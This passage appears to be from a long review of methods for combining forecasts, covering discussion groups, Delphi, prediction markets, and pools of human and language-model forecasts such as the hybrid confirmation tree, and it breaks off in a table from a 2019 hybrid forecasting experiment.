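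Suppose two people estimate 100 and 340 when the true figure is 200. Their average is 220, which has a squared error of 400, while their individual squared errors average 14,800. If each moves halfway toward 220, to 160 and 280, their individual squared errors average 4,000, but the group's average is still 220. Farrell (2011) made a similar point in a letter replying to Lorenz and colleagues, using the payments that students would have earned before and after they saw the other estimates. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, re-analysed the Zurich data by each estimate's distance from the truth and also found a benefit. This benefit helps someone who has to act on one person's estimate, but not an organiser who would have averaged the estimates anyway.

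The average itself can improve if people who are badly wrong revise their estimates more than people who are nearly right. *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) found this in online groups of 40 who judged pictures, estimating, for example, the number of sweets in a jar or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person gave an estimate alone, then revised it twice after seeing the average estimate of the people they were linked to. In 13 groups, each person was linked to four others. In another 13, one central person was linked to everyone, and the rest saw only that person's estimate. Eight control groups revised without seeing any other estimates. The table gives the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of the first estimates.

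| Group | Error at first | Error after two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has four links | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, who starts on the truth's side of the average | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, who starts on the other side | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

In the groups where everyone had equal links, the error fell by 11%, and it fell in 12 of the 13. People with larger errors tended to revise more, so the average moved toward the better-informed members. In the groups with a central person, the result depended on which side of the average that person started on. Organisers could not have chosen a good central person in advance, because accuracy on one question hardly predicted accuracy on another.

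Among the equally linked groups, the seven that estimated percentages improved by about 0.10 standard deviations on average, and the six that estimated counts, calories or prices improved by about 0.04. This is mildly encouraging for forecasting, because probabilities also run from 0 to 100%. But everyone in the experiment was looking at the same photograph, whereas members of a forecasting panel may have read different things.

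### Open discussion

Gürçay and colleagues also ran their own experiment, asking undergraduates 16 factual questions, with 92 to 96 students in each of three conditions. In one condition, students worked alone and answered every question twice. In the other two, students first answered alone, then saw the estimates of the eight to ten people in their group, discussed the question by text chat for 90 seconds, and answered again alone. The chat groups' individual estimates improved significantly on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone improved on none. In one chat condition, the typical error for the height of the tallest building, 2,723 feet, fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148, but the typical error for the share of Americans who own a pet did not fall.

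These are gains for individuals. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2020) reanalyzed the same data in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* and found that the group's average moved closer to the truth in 55% of cases, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

Their explanation is that one person can dominate a chat. The correlation between talkativeness and accuracy was close to zero, which supports Dalkey's complaint about meetings. Discussion therefore tends to pull the average toward the estimate of a more or less random member. This is more likely to help when more members are on the same side of the average as the truth. Suppose four people estimate 100, 110, 120 and 470, which average 200. If the true figure is 150, three of the four are on the right side, so a randomly chosen dominant speaker has a three-in-four chance of pulling the average toward the truth. If the true figure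 is 250, the chance is one in four.

The test used 4,000 people recruited online, in 200 groups of 20. Each group answered one of ten questions. Half the groups chatted for three minutes, and the other half exchanged only numbers over several rounds, as in a simplified Delphi exercise. Overall, neither format reliably improved the average estimate, which moved closer to the truth in 54% of the chat groups and 45% of the groups that exchanged numbers. But chat helped in 69% of groups when most members started on the same side of the average as the truth, and in only 40% when most started on the other side. Which side most members started on made little difference in the groups that exchanged numbers.

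This experiment was larger than the 2017 one but did not reproduce the earlier benefit from exchanging numbers. It also does not settle whether chat or exchanging numbers works better, because the direct comparisons between the two formats were not statistically clear, and the share of groups that improved does not measure how much they improved. An organiser also cannot know beforehand which side of the average the truth is on. Results have been mixed on other questions too. *Communication speeds up but impairs the consensus decision* reports that Simoiu and colleagues tested crowds on 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas and found that herding made some crowds worse while communication made others better.

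Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, propose using the distribution of a group's first estimates as a cue, since organisers can check it without knowing the answer. They re-analysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and measured whether each set of first estimates had a long tail of very high values. Groups did better with influence concentrated in a few people when the estimates had such a tail, and with evenly spread influence when they did not. A few wild guesses can distort a plain average, and an influential person picked at random is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers.

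This advantage of concentrated influence probably does not carry over to forecasts of events, because probabilities cannot exceed 100%. Even for quantities, a better averaging formula can remove much of the distortion caused by very high guesses. In the Zurich experiment, the first guesses of the number of murders averaged 838, but the true number was 198. Their geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting back, was 174.

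### Many small discussions

If one speaker can sway a discussion, averaging the results of several small discussions can partly cancel the speakers' errors. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, tried this with 5,180 people at a live event. Everyone first wrote private answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again in private.

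The main comparisons use the 280 groups with complete answers. The average of four group answers, which came from only 20 people, had 49% less error than the average of all 1,400 first estimates. Participants' own errors fell by 31%. On the questions that nobody discussed, the crowd's average improved by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the gain. One or two group answers were no better than the average of 5 or 10 first estimates, so the benefit appeared only when the researchers combined several discussions.

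Averaging more people's estimates cannot remove an error that they all share, which is why the average of 1,400 estimates could be less accurate than the average from 20 people who had talked in groups. The groups' answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates, so discussion had corrected part of the shared error. Discussion also brought estimates within each group closer together and moved the groups further apart. The groups' remaining errors therefore differed more, so averaging across groups could cancel more of them.

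Navajas and colleagues tested whether the groups had merely applied a formula to the first estimates. They simulated seven such rules, including the mean, the median and a weighting by confidence, and the groups' answers were more accurate than those of any rule. In a follow-up laboratory experiment, 100 participants rated how much various procedures had contributed to their group's answer. Sharing arguments and reasoning together scored 7.7 out of 10 on average, while averaging the members' estimates scored between 3.5 and 5, depending on the question.

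These are large effects for a one-minute conversation. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling. But he notes that a minute is not long for five people to discuss anything, and he would like another research team to replicate it.

*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026) partly explains what groups can do in so little time. The researchers searched more than 1,000 group discussions in text chatrooms for *Fermi estimation*, which means splitting a hard question into parts that are easier to estimate. For example, a group asked how many countries there are in the Southern Hemisphere could go continent by continent, with each member supplying the part they know best.

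In the first experiment, with 500 people, groups that did more to break the problem down made smaller errors. More capable groups might be more likely to reason this way, so in a second experiment, with 240 people, the researchers instructed groups to break the problem down. Those groups were more accurate than a combination of their members' first estimates. In a third experiment, with 160 people, the advantage appeared when groups broke the problem down together, but not when individuals did so alone. The method therefore seems to work by pooling partial knowledge.

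### The Delphi method and its rivals

A Delphi exercise lets people exchange views without letting anyone dominate the discussion. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) counted the results of published experiments. Delphi groups were more accurate than the average of independent estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary interacting groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured procedures.

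A count of wins does not show how large the wins were. Rowe and Wright also warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the method its inventors intended. Experimenters have often recruited students instead of experts, asked them general-knowledge questions, and given them only a mean or median between rounds, without the participants' reasons. A real Delphi exercise might do better than these experiments suggest, but the experiments cannot establish that.

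Graefe and Armstrong (2011) tested four methods against each other in *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets on an Estimation Task*. They recruited 227 people and formed 11 groups per method to answer ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. In a *nominal group*, members write down estimates alone, discuss them in person, and then give final estimates privately.

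The four methods did not differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi beat face-to-face meetings on two questions and matched them on the other eight, while prediction markets did worse than meetings on three and better on none. Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of the participants' earlier individual estimates, but nominal groups and markets improved little on that average. Participants preferred talking in person to working through a computer, and liked the markets least.

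The trial was a hard test for both discussion and markets. The questions did not draw on knowledge spread among different members, so discussion had little information to combine. The groups averaged about five people, which is very few traders for a market. Delphi seems a slightly safer choice than a meeting when everyone knows roughly the same things.

### Forecasts of real events

Discussion can greatly improve a group's answers to factual questions, but similar gains are unlikely for forecasts. Someone in a group of five may know roughly how tall the Eiffel Tower is and can tell the others in a short conversation. When the group discusses whether the central bank will cut its rate in March, no member knows the answer, and discussion cannot remove the error that comes from the event's unpredictability.

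Small groups seem to help with forecasts as well. In *Democratic Forecast*, Dezecache, Dockendorff and colleagues (2022) applied the method to predictions about the future and found that small groups forecast better than individuals and crowds. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), who ran the three-stage design with language models instead of people in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, count this study among the replications of the original finding. It is not quite the independent replication Stafford wanted, because Bahador Bahrami co-wrote both human studies.

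The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over months, forecasters answered questions about geopolitical events, and they could search for information and update their probabilities. The project assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to work in teams, whose members discussed the questions online and then entered their own forecasts. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that teamwork improved forecasts. Team members' probabilities matched observed frequencies more closely and distinguished better between events that happened and events that did not. Training in probability and putting the top 2% of forecasters together in elite teams also improved forecasts.

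Tetlock and Gardner put the team effect in the first year at 23% in *Superforecasting* (2015). Gürçay and colleagues write that team members shared information and reasons, motivated each other and corrected obvious errors in each other's forecasts, so the comparison covers more than an exchange of views. Someone whose teammates expect a contribution may work harder, and a one-off panel would not necessarily get the same benefit.

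*The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, 2012) compared teams with people who worked alone, using more than 2,000 forecasters. Both teams and prediction markets outperformed averages of individual forecasts, and the exact way of combining the forecasts had a large effect. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) confirmed this with later results from the same tournament, comparing markets with polls of forecasters on 261 events with more than 2,400 participants. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polled forecasts. But team polls beat the markets, and were the most accurate method, once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, and adjusted the resulting probabilities.

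The *IDEA protocol* ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines discussion with mechanical pooling. Each participant researches the question and makes a private estimate, then sees the others' estimates and discusses the reasons for the differences. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. Participants can talk directly, which most Delphi exercises do not allow, and they are not asked to reach agreement, as they would be in most meetings.

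Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested the protocol in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*. They assigned 76 participants with varying expertise to eight groups, which remotely made estimates about 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and the discussion round improved both. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording. On the central bank question, for example, two people might disagree only because one counts a cut announced in March that takes effect in April. However, all the groups used the protocol, so the improvement between rounds could partly reflect extra time to think or search.

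### Which features matter

Nearly every procedure that did well began with private estimates. Few of these experiments compared groups that wrote down first estimates with groups that did not, so the value of this step is hard to measure. The case for it is mainly practical, because it gives the organisers a baseline, as does having people commit to a forecast before they see the model's.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes laboratory tests of a version of Delphi in which participants influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions, although they were highly anonymous and saw little information about each other. The groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how likely people were to answer a question confidently but wrongly. Participants who had been willing to admit that they were undecided did most of the learning. A panel in which several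 members have misread the date of the bank's meeting could therefore converge on the mistake without anyone knowing who made it.

The kind of information people exchange seems to matter more than the amount. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that people's estimates improved by comparable amounts whether they saw everyone's estimates or only the average. Gürçay and colleagues cite a Delphi experiment by Best (1974) in which a group that received both numbers and reasons was more accurate than one that received numbers alone. The Fermi estimation experiments also suggest that sharing reasons helps, because people cannot break a problem down together by exchanging only final answers.

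Exchanging reasons can also show people that they are relying on the same evidence, so that they do not count it twice. The theoretical paper *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* lists such overcounting among the failures of voting that successful deliberation reduces. It also identifies four situations in which deliberation makes a majority less likely to be right, all because deliberation increases the overcounting by spreading evidence, so that more people rely on the same facts.

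Averaging private estimates after a discussion protects against a group that has agreed on a wrong answer. In the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, the average of people's private revised estimates was more accurate overall than the average of the group answers, although this varied by question. Taking each person from a different group reduced the error by a further 26% on average, and the average of five revised estimates from five different groups was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first estimates. An organiser with 20 forecasters would therefore do better to hold four discussions of five people than one discussion of 20, and to collect a private forecast from everyone afterwards. Smaller groups also limit how much one talkative member can influence the whole panel.

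## Combining independent forecasts by rule

Pooling separate forecasts mechanically, without letting the panel meet, is the simplest way to stop a talkative member from swaying it. Researchers can easily test this on old forecasts, because platforms record what people predicted and when, and a model can answer the same questions. In most of the studies below, people did not know that anyone would later combine their forecasts with a model's.

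### Averaging compared with showing the number

Few studies compare pooling with revision on the same questions. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) does so with 31 yes-or-no questions on topics ranging from interest rates to the Booker Prize. The questions came from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024, in which 925 people made at least one forecast.

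In the first of two studies, the researchers put each question to twelve language models, three times each, and took the median of all the answers. This "silicon crowd" had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.19 for the median human forecast at about the same date. The models date from 2023 and most of them could not search the web, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Their forecasts were also too high on average, at 57%, when only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. This matters for any pool, because taking the median does not remove an error that most of the models make.

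The second study used only GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model gave a range of probabilities, and the researchers took the midpoint as its forecast. They then told the model the tournament's median forecast and asked it to reconsider, warning it neither to ignore the crowd nor to rely on it too heavily. This improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%, but a plain average of each model's forecast and the human median was even more accurate.

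| Model | Brier score of first forecast | After the model received the human median | Plain average of model and human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The models had the same two numbers as the formula, their own first forecast and the human median, and reasoning about when to trust the crowd does not seem to have helped them. The size of each revision closely followed the distance between the two numbers, with a correlation of 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for Claude 2. Distance alone therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in how far the models moved, and to that extent they were already applying a formula. The remaining variation could have let them beat the average, if they had moved less when the crowd was wrong and more when it was right, but it apparently added more error than it removed.

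Another possible explanation is that the models moved by the wrong amount on average, perhaps a third of the way when half would have been better. The correlations cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because a model that always moved a third of the way and one that always moved two-thirds would both have a correlation of 1.

The sample is also small, at 31 questions. The human crowd's Brier scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 across questions, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.034. Schoenegger and colleagues found the silicon crowd and the human crowd equally accurate to within 0.081, a margin they acknowledged is wide. It is larger than the 0.06 gap in Brier score between the human crowd and a forecaster who always answers 50%.

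Comparing revised forecasts with averages on the same questions removes some of this noise, and the averages were significantly better for both models. But the tests count three runs of a model on each question as separate evidence, giving 93 pairs, although the three runs share one outcome and one human median. If the runs had been identical, the sample would really be 31 pairs, and the test statistics would fall from 2.58 to about 1.5 for GPT-4 and from 3.53 to about 2.0 for Claude 2. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. The correct statistics lie somewhere between these values. The two models' results are also not independent, because both models answered the same questions, six of which concerned Israel or Gaza in the same few months. The researchers had not planned this comparison before they saw the data, and they label it exploratory.

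The comparison also leaves out the human median on its own. If the median had scored 0.12 and had typically differed from GPT-4's forecast by about 24 percentage points, the average of the two would have scored the reported 0.13. The study therefore shows that averaging beat asking the model to revise, but not that adding a model to the crowd helped. Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the crowd's forecast first halved the gain from combining the forecasts. This agrees with the study's result and makes it more credible than 31 questions alone would.

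### What a model adds to a crowd or a market

Two larger studies tested whether a pool beats the human forecast alone. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searches for news, summarises the most relevant articles and takes a trimmed mean of six forecasts from versions of GPT-4. They compared it with crowd forecasts on 914 questions from five platforms. They chose the weights for pooling the two on an earlier set of 840 questions, where the best pool weighted the crowd four times as heavily as the system.

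Alur and colleagues compared their system with prices on actively traded prediction markets about politics, economics and technology. Using 322 markets at five dates each (1,610 forecasts), they looked for the nonnegative weights on the system's forecast and the market price, summing to 1, that gave the lowest Brier score. To score the pool fairly, they fitted the weights for each forecast on all the others. They repeated this on 76 market questions from ForecastBench.

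| Test | Crowd or market alone | Model alone | Weight on the model | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues, all 914 questions | 0.149 | 0.179 | 0.20 | 0.146 |
| Halawi and colleagues, only when the crowd was between 30% and 70% | 0.240 | 0.238 | 0.50 | 0.233 |
| Alur and colleagues, actively traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 | 0.106 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench market questions | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.079 |

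In the first and third rows, the model was clearly worse than the human source, but pooling the two still improved on the human source alone. The gains are small, about 2% for the crowd and 4% for the markets. The crowd's gain of 0.003 is about as large as the standard error of the crowd's score, but a paired comparison would be more precise because the crowd and the pool share most of their error.

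The scores also reveal how much the forecasts disagreed. If the model has weight *w*, then:

score of the pool = weighted average of the two scores − *w*(1 − *w*) × mean squared gap between the two forecasts

For the 914 questions, the weighted average of the two scores is 0.155 and the pool scored 0.146. This implies a mean squared gap of about 0.056 between the crowd's and the system's forecasts, or a typical difference of 24 percentage points. An equal average would have scored about 0.150, no better than the crowd alone. On the actively traded markets, the typical gap was about 21 points, and an equal average would have scored about 0.107, nearly as good as the fitted weights. These estimates use rounded figures, but they fit the theory that careful weighting matters mainly when one forecaster is clearly better.

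A small weight also limits how much a better model can help. When Halawi and colleagues removed the news search and the extra training from their system, its score worsened from 0.179 to 0.206, but the pool's score worsened only from 0.146 to 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone.

A fixed weight does the most harm when the crowd is nearly certain. The system built by Halawi and colleagues rarely gave very low probabilities, which they suspect is a side effect of safety training. If the crowd puts an event at 3% and the system puts it at 20%, the pool gives 6.4%. The event usually does not happen, and the pool then scores slightly worse than the crowd alone. On uncertain questions, the system was about as good as the crowd, and equal weights worked well. An organiser could therefore let the weight depend on the crowd's forecast, as long as the rule is fixed beforehand.

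However, past data can make such a rule look better than it is. On the questions the researchers used to develop the system, it beat an uncertain crowd 0.199 to 0.246, but on the later test questions it was barely ahead, 0.238 to 0.240. The weight of 0.33 for the market pool also calls for caution. Its 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.47, and even that range may be too narrow because the forecasts come from only 322 separate markets.

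The system's forecasts were not fully independent of human crowds. For its extra training, Halawi and colleagues used only past forecasts that had beaten the crowd and were within 15 points of it, and they averaged each one with the crowd's forecast. This taught the model to stay fairly close to typical crowd forecasts, though it did not receive the crowd's forecasts on the test questions. The training slightly improved the pool's score, from 0.148 to 0.146, so it does not appear to have removed disagreement that was useful to the pool.

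On the ForecastBench questions, the pool was worse than the model alone. Alur and colleagues conclude that the market price added nothing to the model's forecasts there. But 76 questions are few for estimating a weight, and the interval for the market's weight runs from 0 to 0.58. The model may also have already seen the market price. In another test on the same questions, the system scored 0.085 without the price in its instructions and 0.075 with it, and the system in the pooling test also scored 0.075. If the pooled forecasts came from a version that had the price, adding the price again could hardly have improved them.

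### Mixed crowds of people and models

These pools combined one human number with one machine number, but a crowd can also contain many people and many models. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) tested such crowds on judgments of news headlines rather than forecasts. Half the headlines were genuine and half had the social groups swapped, so a headline reporting that men were more likely than women to feel better off might appear with the sexes reversed. People had already rated, on a five-point scale, how likely each headline was to be true. Abels and Lenaerts gave the same task to 18 language models and formed crowds of 2 to 16 members from people, models or both.

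The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%. Models made much more similar mistakes. The researchers measured this with the *Q-statistic*, which takes every pair of judges and counts the headlines that both got right (*a*), both got wrong (*b*), or only one of them got right (*c* for the first judge, *d* for the second):

*Q* = (*ab* − *cd*) / (*ab* + *cd*)

The measure of overlap between two judges' correct answers is 1 if one judge's include all of the other's, and 0 if their successes are unrelated. The average was 0.86 between models, 0.39 between people, and 0.55 in mixed crowds.

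The table shows the percentage of headlines that crowds of eight judged correctly. The models in "selected" crowds were those with the best scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, rather than models chosen at random.

| How the crowd combined its answers | People only | Random models | People and random models | Selected models | People and selected models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 61.1 | 65.2 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
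| One learned weight per member | 67.1 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 73.8 | 77.2 |
| Learned weights that vary by topic | 74.9 | 70.1 | 77.7 | 75.2 | 81.3 |

With a simple average and models picked at random, the mixed crowd's performance fell between that of the people and that of the models, so diversity alone did not make up for weaker members. The mixed crowd outperformed both when it contained the better models, or when each member's weight could differ between headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. The learned weights were higher for strong members, usually models, and for people whose strengths complemented those of the strong members.

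Averages of randomly chosen models stopped improving beyond about four models, while crowds of people kept improving as they grew. Crowds of selected models eventually got worse as more were added, because each new model was weaker than the earlier ones and made much the same mistakes. An organiser who already has a few good models is therefore likely to gain more by adding a person than by adding another model.

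Nearly all the models rated good news about White people as more believable than good news about African Americans, and averaging the models preserved this bias. Adding people, whose mistakes differed from the models', and letting the weights vary by topic greatly reduced it.

Gains this large may not carry over to forecasting. The learned weights depended on each member's record of answers to similar headlines, and the researchers tested them on headlines left out of the fitting. To learn such weights, a forecasting panel would need many resolved questions from every member in every topic. Models may also have seen some of the genuine headlines in training, an advantage they would not have on questions about future events. The result for simple averages probably carries over better, since it follows from the members' accuracy and the similarity of their errors.

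### The hybrid confirmation tree

All these rules consult everyone on every question. The *hybrid confirmation tree* saves some human effort. One person and an AI independently make yes-or-no decisions, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides independently. The result always matches a majority vote among the two people and the AI, because the second person's vote can change the outcome only when the first two disagree.

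Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, worked out when the rule should do well. Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the machine with probability *q*, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Then:

accuracy of the tree = *pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong but both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong but the machine and the second person are right. If people are right 70% of the time and the machine 80%, the tree is right 82.6% of the time and needs 1.38 people per question on average. A majority vote of three people is right 78.4% of the time and needs 2.42 people on average, if the third person votes only to break a tie.

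The tree is more accurate than the three-person vote whenever the machine is more accurate than a person, because the tree replaces one of the voters with the machine. The tree overrules the machine only when both people disagree with it, so it is more accurate than the machine alone only if the two people are right more often than not in those cases. With people who are right 70% of the time, this holds until the machine's accuracy reaches about 84%. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 86.8% of the time. If the two people tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence against the machine, and the limit is lower.

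Berger and colleagues then applied the rule to six existing datasets, two of which contain forecasts of real events. The first came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which also tested whether seeing model forecasts helped people. The researchers used only participants who had not seen any, 111 people recruited online who made 1,055 forecasts on 52 questions. The machine was a statistical model of trends over time, not a language model. The second dataset, ForecastBench, had 21,302 forecasts by 500 members of the public on 422 questions, and the machine was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers counted human probabilities above 50% as "yes" and those below as "no". For the machine they used the cut-off that made the tree most accurate, and they checked that a cut-off chosen on some questions worked about as well on others.

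The tree was 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people in the competition data and 4.5 points more accurate in ForecastBench. It also beat votes of up to 15 people, and needed 28% fewer human decisions than the three-person vote in the competition data. In both datasets, however, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree.

The second person added so little because, in the competition data, people agreed with one another far more than with the machine. This is unsurprising, since they had been given the same charts and news articles. A second person who has read the same material often repeats the first person's mistake, and together they can outvote a machine that was right.

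Adding the weaker forecaster did improve on the stronger one alone in the pools of Halawi and colleagues and Alur and colleagues. Those pools could give the weaker forecaster a weight of a fifth or a third, whereas the tree always gives the people two votes out of three. Their human forecasts also came from a whole crowd or an active market, a much stronger source than the tree's one or two members of the public. The tree looks like a poor choice for a panel of amateurs working with a strong model if accuracy is the only aim.

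In the ForecastBench comparison, the model's entry is labeled "with freeze values", which probably means its instructions included the current market price or the latest figure in a data series. Alur and colleagues report that the best language model entries in the original benchmark relied on market prices. Part of the tree's advantage over members of the public may therefore come from the traders who set those prices.

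Turning probabilities into yes or no also discards much of the information in a forecast. In the central bank example, the panel's 70% and the model's 90% both count as "yes", so the tree accepts "yes" and nobody looks into the twenty-point gap. Forecasts of 49% and 51% would bring in a second person although they hardly differ. Someone deciding how much to spend on protection against a rate rise needs the probability itself. The tree could instead bring in a second person whenever the two probabilities differ by more than a set amount, and then average all three. Neither of the two papers on the tree tests this.

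### The tree compared with the advice format

A second paper, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tree with the advice format using ten datasets with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. The datasets covered skin cancer, colonoscopy, online reviews, deepfake videos, news headlines and the chance that an offender would be arrested again. Only the last involves a prediction about the future, and none involves world events.

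The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled estimate was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. Four of the datasets also included a total of 16 versions in which the AI explained its recommendation. The tree was better in 11 of these, about equal in two and worse in three. All three losses came from a task in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right only 51% of the time, so they were of little use as tie-breakers.

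The advantage comes from how each method settled disagreements, which arose in about a third of cases. The AI was right in most of these (about 21% of all cases) and wrong in the rest (13% of all cases).

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Tree: second person gave the right answer | Advice format: person ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 71% | 34% |
| AI was wrong | 47% | 80% |

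People who received advice mostly kept their own answer. That protected them when the AI was wrong, but they also rejected two-thirds of its correct recommendations. The tie-breakers were seeing the case for the first time, so they had no answer of their own to defend. They agreed with the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong.

The tie-breakers were only slightly better than people who received advice at telling when the AI was right. They sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a difference of 18 points. People who received advice sided with it 34% and 20% of the time, a difference of 14 points. Most of the tree's gain therefore came from following the AI more often on tasks where the AI was usually right. If these percentages stayed fixed, the tree would be more accurate than giving people advice as long as the AI was right in more than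 about 47% of disagreements. In the ten datasets it was right in about 62%. Below 47%, people's reluctance to change their minds would be an advantage.

A better way of giving advice could therefore close some of the gap. Berger and colleagues modelled advice-taking as two separate abilities, telling good advice from bad and following advice about as often as it deserves. In the hotel review data, the AI was right 87% of the time, and people would have matched or beaten the tree by following the AI more often. In the book review data, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, they would have needed to become much better at spotting its mistakes.

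The tree also used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, while the advice format always used one. Some of the 4.45 points may therefore come from the second opinion rather than from independence, and that part would remain if the second person also saw the AI's answer.

The tree's accuracy depends on who breaks the tie. In five of the datasets, people were sorted by how well they did without AI. When one of the weakest people went first and one of the strongest broke ties, the tree was 17 points more accurate than giving the weak person AI advice. With a weak tie-breaker, it did 1 to 3 points worse than advice. Organisers who have only a little of their best forecaster's time could therefore use it on the questions where a less experienced colleague and the model disagree.

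### What old forecasts cannot show

In these re-analyses, people made their forecasts believing that their own answers counted. Tournament forecasters were competing for a good personal score, and participants in the experiments were deciding the cases in front of them. Nobody told them that a formula would set the final number, perhaps with four-fifths of the weight on another forecast. People who knew this might do less research, particularly if they thought the model would catch their mistakes, or they might take more care because their forecast would be the only human check on the model. These data cannot show which reaction is more common.

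Knowing the formula could also tempt people to misreport. Suppose a panel member believes the chance of a rate cut is 70% and expects the model's forecast to be 90%. If the formula is an equal average and the member cares about the published number, they can enter 50% to bring it to 70%. If the member has only a fifth of the weight, even entering 0% leaves the published forecast at 72%. Scoring each person's own forecast with a proper rule such as the Brier score removes the temptation for anyone who cares mainly about their score, but not for someone who wants to influence a decision. The people in the re-analyses had no such reason to exaggerate, because they did not know about the pool.

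The tie-breakers in the tree were also simulated. The researchers paired people who had already judged the same case and treated one of them as the second decision-maker. A real tie-breaker would know from being asked that a colleague and the AI had disagreed. That might prompt a closer look, or it might make them keener to learn which answer was the AI's. If they found out, the tree would become a form of advice.

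Independence is also harder to guarantee in a live panel. Panel members can usually use the same model as the organisers, and some may consult it before writing down their own forecasts. The formula would then count the model's evidence twice without the organisers knowing.

An experiment could measure the effect on effort directly. Organisers could tell a random half of a panel that a formula would combine their forecasts with a model's, and tell the other half that their own forecasts were final. They could then compare how accurate each half was and how long it spent forecasting. None of these studies did this.

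## People who see a model's forecast

Researchers can learn how people respond to a model from experiments that give them its forecast as advice, but not from old forecasts. People might correct the model's mistakes, but they might also ignore good advice, adopt bad advice, or make forecasts too similar to be worth averaging.

### Statistical forecasts in a tournament

The largest experiment predates language models. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency behind the Good Judgment Project's tournament, later ran the *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* to test whether machine forecasts could improve a human crowd's. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of one team's system, which 547 people recruited online used from April to November 2019 to forecast 398 questions on subjects such as elections, disease and exchange rates.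 The machine forecasts came from statistical models that mostly extended the trend in past figures, such as a country's interest rate. The models could not discuss their forecasts, and people could see a machine forecast on only 177 of the questions.

The team randomly assigned its forecasters to see charts of past data, the charts plus a trend model's forecast, or both plus tools for adjusting them. IARPA's evaluators separately ran a control group of 538 people, who used a different website with neither charts nor machine forecasts. To compare easy and hard questions fairly, the researchers rescaled the Brier scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on each question, with lower scores still better.

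| What people saw | Average score | Median score | 25th percentile (better forecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither charts nor machine forecasts (control) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and a machine forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Charts, a machine forecast and tools to adjust it | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

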